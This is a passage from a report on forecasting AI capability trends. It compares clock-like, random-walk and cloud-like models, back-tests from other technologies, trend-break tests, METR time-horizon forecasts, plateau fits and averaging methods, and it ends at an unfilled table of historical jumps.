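The cloud-like model's central forecast is no change. In this model, the average monthly rise of 0.25 doublings is due to chance, so a typical monthly step, measured from zero, is √(0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.43 doublings. After a year, the one-standard-deviation range is about 0.4 to 2.8 times today's value.

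The same calculation at other distances gives these multiples of today's level:

| Months ahead | Central forecast (clock and random walk) | Clock, one standard deviation | Random walk, one standard deviation | Cloud, one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.1 to 3.7 | 1.5 to 5.5 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| 12 | 8 | 6 to 11 | 3 to 22 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
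| 24 | 64 | 45 to 90 | 12 to 340 | 0.2 to 4.3 |

The clock and random-walk models give practically the same forecast one month ahead. At two years, the clock model's range spans a factor of two, while the random walk's spans a factor of almost 30. Anyone who publishes a narrow interval for a two-year forecast is therefore assuming clock-like progress, even if they don't say so.

The cloud model fits this record poorly. If each step had no preferred direction, an average of 0.25 over 24 steps would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is very unlikely. A forecaster who still prefers the cloud model has to argue that whatever caused the past rise is about to stop, which requires evidence about causes that this record does not provide.

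### Back-tests on other technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the earlier of two large tests, comparing six proposed laws of progress on cost and production data for 62 technologies, each covering between 10 and 39 years. Under the generalised version of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, and the other three laws combine these or add a time lag.

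For each law, they chose a past date, fitted the law to data from before it, forecast later costs and measured the error in the logarithm of cost. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. They dropped a combination of the two from the comparison because it fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later data. For the remaining five laws, the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 for each further year forecast. In the solar example, the expected error was a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and a factor of about five for 2030.

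The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between laws. A forecaster therefore gains more from knowing how noisy a technology is than from choosing the best law.

Moore's law and Wright's law performed so similarly because production grew exponentially in nearly all the technologies. Under exponential growth, a trend over time and a trend over production are equivalent. The same problem applies to AI, where inputs have also grown steadily. A trend over time works while spending on inputs keeps its pace, but it can't be used to predict what happens when the pace changes.

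Nagy and colleagues fitted lines, treating progress as clock-like. Farmer and Lafond used much of the same data but assumed a random walk with drift. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made every forecast the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in total, basing each on only the six most recent years. To pool technologies as different as milk and transistors, they divided each forecast error by the technology's own estimated volatility.

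The squared errors grew with distance in proportion to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, as the simple random walk predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this with one extra parameter, *θ*, for how much of each shock carries over into the next step. At *θ* = 0 the shocks are independent. At *θ* = −1 the next step cancels each shock completely, which gives the clock-like model. A positive *θ* means a good year tends to be followed by another good one.

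The value that matched the errors was 0.63. Estimates for individual technologies were unreliable because the records are short, but of the 45 left after excluding eight where the calculation had probably failed, 35 were positive. Five of the eight excluded estimates were exactly −1, the value for clock-like progress. Even if all five technologies did progress like clocks, they would be a small minority.

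In the worked example, a *θ* of 0.63 would widen the twelve-month range from 3- to 22-fold to about 2- to 32-fold. This estimate is rough, because Farmer and Lafond used yearly data, and averaging prices over a year can itself make neighbouring steps look alike. Still, the correction moves the forecast further from the clock-like model, which would give a narrower range.

Farmer and Lafond also in effect tested how quickly old data stop being useful, by varying the length of history used for each forecast from 4 steps to 16. If rates of progress decayed as Almond and Genco's political regularities did, adding older data should eventually have made the forecasts worse. Instead, errors kept falling as the history got longer, roughly as they would if each technology had a constant rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond note several clear breaks, but these were not frequent or large enough to spoil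 the forecasts.

Technological progress in general therefore looks like a random walk with a lasting drift and persistent shocks. Its direction can be forecast better than a cloud's, but it strays from its expected path much more than a clock does.

The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, with a yearly volatility of about 15%, when Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast it. Their central forecast for 2030 was less than a fifth of the 2013 price, but they also gave about a 5% chance that the price would be higher than in 2013.

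Applying this to AI calls for care. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium, and only four as hardware. They measured cost, whereas AI forecasts are usually about capability. They collected whatever series were available, then dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. This removed most of the cloud-like technologies before the test began. A forecaster may treat AI as an improving technology, given its record, but the test can't show that a technology that has been improving will continue to do so.

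The same study also found that technologies that improved faster were noisier, which counts against expecting AI progress to be both fast and smooth. On a linear fit, each extra unit of yearly improvement came with about 0.76 units of extra volatility, and the relation explained 87% of the differences in volatility between technologies. A time horizon that doubles every seven months improves by 1.7 doublings a year, so the fitted line would imply a yearly volatility of 1.3 doublings and no progress in about one year in ten. This extrapolates beyond the data, because AI is improving faster than any of the 53 technologies. But the ECI record stood almost still between March 2023 and February 2024, so a year with almost no progress would have a precedent.

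### The case for regularity in AI

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, brought Nagy and colleagues' results into AI forecasting and complained that nobody had yet built a model of AI progress that could be extrapolated. The best-known defence of extrapolation is now Joel Becker's blog post *Straight lines on graphs*, which argues that AI progress is remarkably regular as well as rapid. Becker, who works on the time-horizon research at METR, says that in his experience people are persuaded by making their own guesses and seeing that the straight line is repeatedly more accurate, rather than by this argument.

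The trend lines that correctly predicted the date of Kasparov's defeat support the clock-like model. But MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, points out that many other predictions were too pessimistic, even though chess programs had improved steadily for two decades.

Becker also suggests that different abilities improve at about the same rate from different starting levels. For example, AI systems are much worse at operating a computer by sight than at programming, but METR's estimates show time horizons growing at a very similar pace in both. He starts by assuming that writing quality and research taste also double every three to seven months, even if they are far behind today. He calls this a useful first guess and does not think it is literally true. If it is roughly right, a forecaster can apply the growth rate of a well-measured ability to a badly measured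 one, and needs to estimate only the second ability's current level.

The obvious objection is that the slope appears to have changed in 2024. Many people credit the change to reinforcement learning, but Becker doubts that this is the main cause. He suggests that the tasks METR can score easily have become more like the tasks companies train on, so the measured gains are real but cover an increasingly narrow part of what people do. Some of METR's harder tasks may also favour AI, because the system can call a scoring program repeatedly while it works. Or the change may be luck, since the trend rests on only about 20 effective data points.

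Luck has become a weaker explanation since METR's November 2026 update, as Becker expected it would if the faster pace continued. The narrow-task explanation has held up better, because the models did poorly in that update on work that needs judgement.

Becker admits that his post illustrates the intuition more than it proves it. A trend line that beats people's guesses shows that progress has a lasting direction, but a random walk with drift has one too. Much of the evidence for regularity therefore counts against the cloud without favouring the clock over the random walk. Curve fitting has the same limitation. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, notes that METR's original study compared an exponential curve with a linear and a hyperbolic one and found that the exponential fitted substantially better. All three curves are clock-like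 models, and none allows for a shock with permanent effects.

### The case for irregularity in AI

The break in the ECI trend that began with the first reasoning models also provides the best argument for the cloud-like model. If progress were clock-like, the index should have drifted back towards its old trend line, but the gap grew instead. At least one large shock has therefore been permanent, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier scores.

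Becker's own account of reinforcement learning supports this argument. He imagines that training on broad data raises abilities everywhere, while later training on specific tasks raises the abilities a company has chosen to pay for. Companies have so far chosen software engineering and AI research, but Becker notes that they could redirect their effort later. The pace in any one field then depends partly on decisions companies have yet to make, which is very close to what Popper meant by plastic control. A line fitted to past scores contains no information about those decisions.

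Electronics offers the best evidence that such bursts are normal even in a field famous for steady progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to track the best available specifications for 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as an advance, and 77.8% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. On average, 79.3% of the total gain over the three years from the start of an advance came in the first year.

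They then tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities. One set of models used only the history of each capability, and another added 20 indicators of the surrounding market, including the mix of products and the competition among manufacturers. The timing of the bursts was hard to predict from past trends, and the extra indicators did not improve the forecasts.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. A window that begins with a large gain will have a large first year more or less by construction, even in a random walk. The study shows that gains come in jumps, but not that the average rate over a decade is unpredictable. Farmer and Lafond's results on transistors and memory chips suggest that it can be predicted. How often to expect very large jumps in AI needs a separate estimate.

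The measure itself could also become irregular if METR's scale has another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those tested so far. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a check that assumes a straight line would miss such a stretch.

Published intervals seldom allow for irregular progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its trend three years, to October 2028, and forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. At the implied doubling time of about four months, the trend would go from 17 to 30 weeks in only about three months. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, three years would bring ten doublings rather than nine, and the time horizon would exceed the upper end of the interval. The paper calls the forecast naive and acknowledges that the trend may already have changed.

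People also cite the forecasters' own record as evidence that AI is unpredictable. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. This record fits Becker's view at least as well. An erratic process should surprise people in both directions, but both revisions moved the date earlier, as happens when people keep underestimating a steady trend.

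On balance, the cloud-like model accounts better for shocks, since a strictly clock-like model cannot explain the change of slope in 2024. The clock-like model accounts better for the direction of progress, because a purely cloud-like one cannot explain why trend lines have forecast so well. This leaves something like the random walk with drift, although the 2024 change suggests that the drift itself can vary.

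### Telling the models apart

A forecaster can tell clock-like and cloud-like models apart by measuring how fast forecast errors grow with how far ahead the forecasts reach. The forecaster picks a past date, fits the trend to earlier data, forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, and records the squared errors. Repeating this from many starting dates gives an average squared error for each forecast length.

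In the worked example, squared error at twelve months is about 1.3 times the one-month figure for the clock and about 17 times for the random walk. If errors grow faster than the square of the distance, the rate of progress is probably changing, since Farmer and Lafond note that such processes are easy to construct. Soft regularities would leave this pattern. If predicting "no change" does as well as extending the line, the line has no useful direction, which is a sign of a cloud.

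A second check compares only neighbouring steps. If progress is clock-like, an unusually large step tends to precede a small one, as the measure returns to its trend line. In a random walk, the size of one step doesn't help predict the size of the next. If large steps tend to follow large steps, that is evidence against both models, and Farmer and Lafond found this pattern in most technologies.

Either check is hard to apply to AI. Time-horizon data cover only about seven years, and some of that is needed for the first fit, which leaves only a handful of one-year forecasts that do not overlap. Farmer and Lafond solved this problem by pooling 53 technologies. Pooling AI benchmarks is less helpful, because the same models are tested on all of them and the same breakthrough would raise scores on them together. Sarma and colleagues count agreement between trends in compute, benchmark scores and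 task horizons as grounds for confidence, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the trends had separate causes.

Measurement error also makes a random walk look like a clock. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Such errors are temporary, so the next reading falls back towards the trend. With monthly shocks of 0.35 doublings, a random walk takes about seven months to accumulate as much uncertainty from real changes in capability. Back-tests that look only one or two months ahead would therefore mostly reflect measurement error.

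To check significance, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial records from their model, each as short as the real ones, and ran the same back-test on every record to see what errors the model would produce. A forecaster can do this for AI with both a clock and a random walk, adding METR's measurement error to each. If the errors from the real record are typical of one set of simulations and rare in the other, the forecaster can tell which model fits better. If they are typical of both, the record is too short to justify the clock's narrow interval.

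In the second case the random walk is the safer choice for any forecast more than a few months ahead. Its central estimate is almost the same, so the forecaster loses little by using it. Preparing for a 3- to 22-fold rise also covers a 6- to 11-fold rise, while preparing only for the narrower range leaves a planner unprepared for the wider one if the shocks turn out to be permanent.

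## Extrapolating a trend that may have changed

A random walk with drift allows for permanent shocks but assumes a constant average pace. The pace of AI progress, however, seems to have risen in 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend has to decide whether such a change is real and, if so, how much of the older data is still useful.

### Testing for a break

If the forecaster knows the date of a possible break in advance, they can use a simple test that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. The test compares one line fitted to the whole record with separate lines fitted before and after the date, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the squared errors by more than expected by chance. If only the slope may change, the test statistic has to exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level.

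Forecasters usually choose the date of a suspected trend break by looking at the chart, and even a steady trend with noise will seem to bend somewhere. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much stronger the evidence for a break must be when the date is chosen this way. If the break could fall anywhere in the middle 70% of the record, the 5% critical value for a change in one parameter rises from 3.8 to nearly 9.

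Both tests measure fit to data the forecaster already has. For forecasting, it matters more whether allowing for a break would have produced better predictions.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran that comparison in April 2026, fitting eight curves to each of four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, using item response theory to put all the models on one scale, and built the fourth similarly from WeirdML.

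| Curve | Score *y* after *t* years | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Two lines, for reasoning and other models | *a*₁ + *b*₁*t* and *a*₂ + *b*₂*t* | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one break | A single line, or two pieces if the data favour a break | May change once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
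| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

The back-test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted all the later scores. It then added the next model to the training data, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. It recorded the typical error for the next release and for releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to use the six-month error as the main test.

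Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates a value for each day between records. It also tested whether the ranking of the curves changed when it dropped single models or a tenth of the daily series.

Two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The estimate that progress became two to three times as fast comes from comparing the slopes of the two lines. A single line predicted best on WeirdML. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

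This is good evidence that the pace rose, but much weaker evidence about the pace now. On each of the three measures, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The choice of curve matters little for forecasts six months ahead, but the forecasts diverge quickly after that. Two lines imply a new constant pace, while a hyperbola fitted to the same scores reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate.

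The back-tests also used little data, as Epoch AI started each one with only enough to give each curve four or five points. The winning curve had some benefit of hindsight, because forecasters in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to. The label "reasoning" doesn't isolate one change either. In the same few months, developers also began to use much more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning. The three measures lean towards mathematics and code, which limits the result further.

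### A possible second break

The METR study of Anthropic points to another change of slope, in October 2025. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest unreleased models.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The interval is also so wide that a forecaster who uses its upper end will predict almost twice as much progress over the next year as one who uses its lower end.

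Another reason not to apply the 1.9 to the whole field is that, as Naam notes, much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind and takes the lead must improve faster than the frontier, even if the frontier's pace never changes.

METR's time horizons do not clearly show a second break. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since the start of 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is if anything slightly slower. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, and a difference of this size means little, but a doubling of the frontier's pace in late 2025 should have been visible.

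A premature alarm in May 2026 shows why it helps to look at more than one measure. METR estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and some commentators said METR's chart was broken. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the broader ECI, and that METR's chart for 80% success looked much less dramatic. METR had itself warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

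### How much of the past to use

If the slope changed in 2024, fitting a line only to data since then excludes the old trend but leaves few points. Fitting it to all the data since 2019 gives more points, but it averages the old slope with the new one and so gets the current slope wrong. The two fits differ greatly on METR's data.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon that METR now puts at about 3 hours. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached 3 × 2² = 12 hours fourteen months later, in October 2026. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached 3 × 2^3.5, or about 34 hours. METR's November update put recent models at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is much closer to the four-month trend.

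That comparison slightly overstates how well a forecaster could have done, because nobody had those exact numbers in August 2025. METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes. The new task suite raised the estimate to 214 minutes in January 2026, and in March METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth.

Estimated growth was also faster on the new suite. The horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, partly because the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for early models make the trend steeper, as do higher estimates for recent ones.

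A fairer test uses only what forecasters knew at the time. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days for the long run, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's January 2026 figures provide a second starting point, at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each rate to early October 2026 gives these forecasts:

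| Forecast made in | Data behind the growth rate | Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Long-run record | 210 days | 9 hours |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | 185 days | 11 hours |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days | 21 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 29 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 63 hours |

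In August 2025, even the shortest window gave a forecast of only about half the eventual result. In January 2026, the shortest window's forecast was more than 50% too high, and the middle window's came closest. The 40-hour result is also uncertain, because METR changed the tasks again before November. An error of 50% in that result would change which January forecast looks best, but the forecasts of 9 and 11 hours would still be too low.

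Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann found in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007) that keeping some data from before a break can improve a forecast, even if the forecaster knows when the break happened. The old data bias the estimate but make it less noisy.

For a random walk with drift, the balance has a simple form. Let there be *m* steps since the break and *n* before it, each with shocks of standard deviation *σ*, and let the drift have changed by *D*. Using only the recent steps gives an estimate with squared error *σ*²/*m*. Using all of them gives

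*σ*²/(*m* + *n*) + (*n*/(*m* + *n*))² *D*².

The first term is the noise and the second is the bias from the old drift. Setting the two errors equal and simplifying shows that the old data help as long as

*D* < *σ* √(1/*m* + 1/*n*).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two estimated drifts. Old data are therefore worth keeping unless the true change exceeds one standard error, a much lower threshold than statistical significance requires.

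A change from doubling every seven months to doubling every four raises the drift by 0.107 doublings a month. This example assumes monthly shocks of 0.35 doublings, as in the earlier worked example, and five years of data before the break. With 12 months of data since the break, the change is just below the threshold of 0.111, so the old data still help slightly. With 24 months, the threshold falls to 0.085, and the forecaster should drop the old data. A forecaster who dated the break to September 2024 would therefore have been right to keep the old data in August 2025, but right to drop them by now.

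In practice the forecaster doesn't know *D*, and an estimate from a short window is poor. With eight months of such data, the forecaster could estimate the monthly drift of 2025 only to within about 0.12, a range that allows doubling times from three to ten months. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths, which avoids having to choose a single length.

The choice of trend makes a large difference to longer-range forecasts. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* finds that the seven-month trend reaches tasks of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, at the end of 2029, while the four-month trend reaches them at the end of 2027. But from 40 hours in October 2026, only about two more doublings are needed. Even if growth fell back to one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around the end of 2027. The two-year gap between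 the original dates has nearly closed because most of it came from different predictions about growth that has already happened.

Compromising between the slow and fast trends gave a better forecast than the slow trend alone, but it was still too low. In January, for example, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she went higher because the recent pace might be faster. By the autumn, the horizon had already reached about 40 hours.

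### Forecasts of a plateau

The changes of pace so far have been upward, but a trend can also flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, made the best-known case for an approaching plateau in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models:

*h*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

*C* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the turning point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its monthly gains start to shrink. The estimated turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

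Their more elaborate model treats capability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They placed the turning point for base models at 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. They also proved that multiplying several staggered S-curves gives roughly exponential growth until the last of them levels off. On this view, the straight line on METR's chart depended on a new technique arriving as the old one levelled off, and there is no guarantee that another will follow.

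The S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes on METR's horizons, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising errors in logarithms. They also judged both curves on the data used to fit them. Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

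Both dates can now be checked. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. In June 2025 the record was between the 94 minutes of OpenAI's o3, released in April, and the 109 minutes of xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so the simple curve implied a ceiling of about 200 minutes. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although its wide interval included 200. The later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours. The change of task suite raised other recent models' estimates by 7% to 55%, which is too little to explain why Opus 4.6's estimate was more than three times the implied ceiling.

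The two-part model was harder to refute at first, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. METR's seven-month trend, extended from the last model in the data, gives about six hours for that month. If the base part has nearly levelled off by then, the reasoning part can at most double the total, to about 13 hours. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours that spring, and the horizon was about 40 hours by autumn, so this forecast failed too.

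It failed for tasks that a program can score. The best evidence for something like a plateau is still the nearly flat 80% horizon on OpenAI's staff tasks.

### Why the ceiling stays hidden

Data from the early part of an S-curve give almost no information about where the ceiling is, as a little algebra shows. A ceiling may therefore still exist even though these two fits failed.

Far below the ceiling, the S-curve is almost identical to the exponential *C*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

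*h*(*t*) / (*C*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))) = 1 − *h*(*t*)/*C*.

The S-curve therefore falls below its own exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the shortfall is 1%, and at the turning point it is 50%.

Today's horizon is about 40 hours. If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, the horizon should be 4% below the exponential path, and if it is 10,000 hours, 0.4% below. No current test can detect a difference of that size. In METR's January 2026 suite, which had reduced the uncertainty, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. A fitted ceiling would therefore depend on the errors in the last few measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit an S-curve because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

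Low ceilings are easier to rule out. An S-curve's growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so with a ceiling of 100 hours, a horizon of 40 hours should be growing at 60% of its early rate. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened to six. METR found no such slowdown in November, so a ceiling near 100 hours is unlikely. Signs of a higher ceiling would appear late. An S-curve that begins with a four-month doubling time goes from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in about 13 months, and at a tenth its growth rate is still only 10% below the early rate.

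### How long a trend of unknown cause lasts

Someone with no explanation for a trend can still estimate the odds that it will continue. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process is likely to continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the argument in 1993.

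Suppose a trend has lasted *a* months, and the forecaster has come across it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least another *t* months if that fraction is no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

probability of lasting another *t* months = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

The trend that began with the first reasoning models in September 2024 is 27 months old. The chance that it lasts another year is 27/(27 + 12), or 69%, and the chance that it lasts another 27 months is one half. Alexander dates the trend from 2019 instead and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

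Alexander uses the rule against people who announce a slowdown without a model of its cause. He lists forecasts that predicted levelling off year after year, including United Nations projections of falling birth rates, official projections of solar power, and the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. These trends must all flatten eventually, but that does not make them likely to flatten in the year of the forecast.

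The rule's weak point is that it depends on the trend's age, which the forecaster can't calculate without deciding what counts as the same trend. The rule doesn't determine that. Counting from GPT-2 in February 2019 gives an 89% chance that the trend lasts another year, while counting from the possible break in October 2025 gives 54%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of a change. The trend of 2019 to 2024 ended in an acceleration, so the 31% chance of a change within a year has to cover speeding up as well as slowing down.

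The rule is wrong when the forecaster did not start studying the trend at a random time, for example because a disappointing score prompted them to look. It is also wrong if breaks occur at a constant rate, because a trend's age then doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. If breaks come once every four years on average, any trend, new or old, has a 78% chance of getting through the next year without one.

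Forecasters who know what drives a trend should use that knowledge instead of the rule. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay for its successor. For AI, *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no clear slowdown, so a slowdown, if it comes, is more likely in 2027.

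### What forecasting research recommends

Economists have had to forecast during recessions, oil shocks and policy changes, and they have tested methods that work even when the forecaster doesn't know whether a break has happened. Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) that shifts in level cause most serious forecast failures. After such a shift, a model that keeps pulling its forecasts back towards the old level will be wrong in the same direction every time. They recommend restarting the forecast from the latest value.

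Restarting a forecast from the latest value makes it noisier, so it helps only if the level has shifted enough. Suppose a measure scatters around a steady level with variance *σ*². A forecast from the long-run average has an expected squared error of *σ*², while a forecast from the latest value has 2*σ*², because the latest value is noisy too. After the level shifts by *s*, the error of the old average rises to *σ*² + *s*², while that of the restarted forecast is still 2*σ*². Restarting is therefore more accurate when the shift is larger than *σ*, the typical scatter. It cuts the expected squared error by 60% if the shift is 2*σ*, and doubles it if there was no shift.

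In January 2026, extending the trend from Opus 4.5 at the long-run doubling time of 196 days gave a forecast time horizon of 16 hours for October. Restarting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, with the same slow growth rate, gives 28 hours. The restart removed more than half of the forecast error without requiring forecasters to decide whether the growth rate had changed. This was partly luck, because restarting from either end of Opus 4.6's wide interval would have given a worse forecast than the original line.

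Another remedy is to let the trend fade. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the damped trend in 1985. If the current slope is *μ*, the forecast *τ* steps ahead is

*y*ₜ + *μ*(*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*τ*),

where *φ* is a number slightly below 1. Each further step adds a little less than the one before.

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has run since 1982, tested such methods. In the fourth, held in 2018, organisers and entrants forecast 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. Extending the latest trend in a straight line gave an average percentage error of 13.8%, slightly worse than the 13.6% from ignoring the trend and repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment. Damping the trend reduced the error to 12.7%, and a simple average of forecasts with no trend, a full trend and a damped trend reduced it to 12.6%. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations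 of methods.

Scott Armstrong's 2001 review of 30 earlier comparisons found that averaging forecasts with equal weights cut errors by about 12.5%, with a range from 3% to 24%. The gains are modest, but averaging takes almost no extra effort.

Damping would have made AI forecasts less accurate over the past year. Starting from GPT-5's 3-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, damping with *φ* at 0.95 a month gives a forecast of only 16 hours in October 2026, compared with 34 without damping. A damped trend also implies a plateau, in this case at about 80 hours. Most of the competition's series were ordinary business data, in which a strong recent trend often fades, but the rates of improvement in Farmer and Lafond's technologies mostly persisted. For AI, damping makes more sense as one forecast among several than as the default.

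The three windows gave January 2026 forecasts of 16, 29 and 63 hours. Their geometric mean, the natural average for a quantity that grows by doubling, is 31 hours, which is closer to 40 than any of the three. The three forecasts from August 2025 were all too low, so their average of 13 hours was worse than the best of them. Averaging helps most when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so a forecaster gains more from adding a method that works differently than from adding another window.

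The same approach gives four forecasts for October 2027, starting from 40 hours. A seven-month doubling time gives about 130 hours, and METR's 131-day doubling time gives 280. A 3.6-month doubling time gives 400 hours, or 215 with damping at 0.95 a month. The geometric mean of the four is about 240 hours, or six working weeks. All four start from the same rough estimate of 40 hours, so averaging them cannot correct an error in it.

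## Estimating the chance and size of a jump

The forecasts for October 2027 are all based on the assumption that progress will continue in steps of the usual size. A jump would be far larger than any of those steps, so the recent record of AI provides little evidence of how likely one is. Forecasters can use the longer histories of other technologies to estimate how often jumps happen and how large they are.

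### Measuring a jump in years of progress

The largest collection of past jumps is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept extending until 2020. It measures each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, gaining 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

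For a measure that grows exponentially, the same calculation uses doublings. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 tasks that take four minutes. That is three doublings, or 21 months at one doubling every seven months. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so it arrived about 17 months early. Dating GPT-3.5 to March 2022, as Epoch AI's extended ECI data does, makes GPT-4 only nine months early.

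AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it equalled 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equalled more. It called a jump robust if, in its subjective judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable continuation would have reached the new point.

### The ten largest clear cases

The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They then found historical data for each one. The full study covers 38 trends, although the blog post that summarises it counts 37. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

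| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
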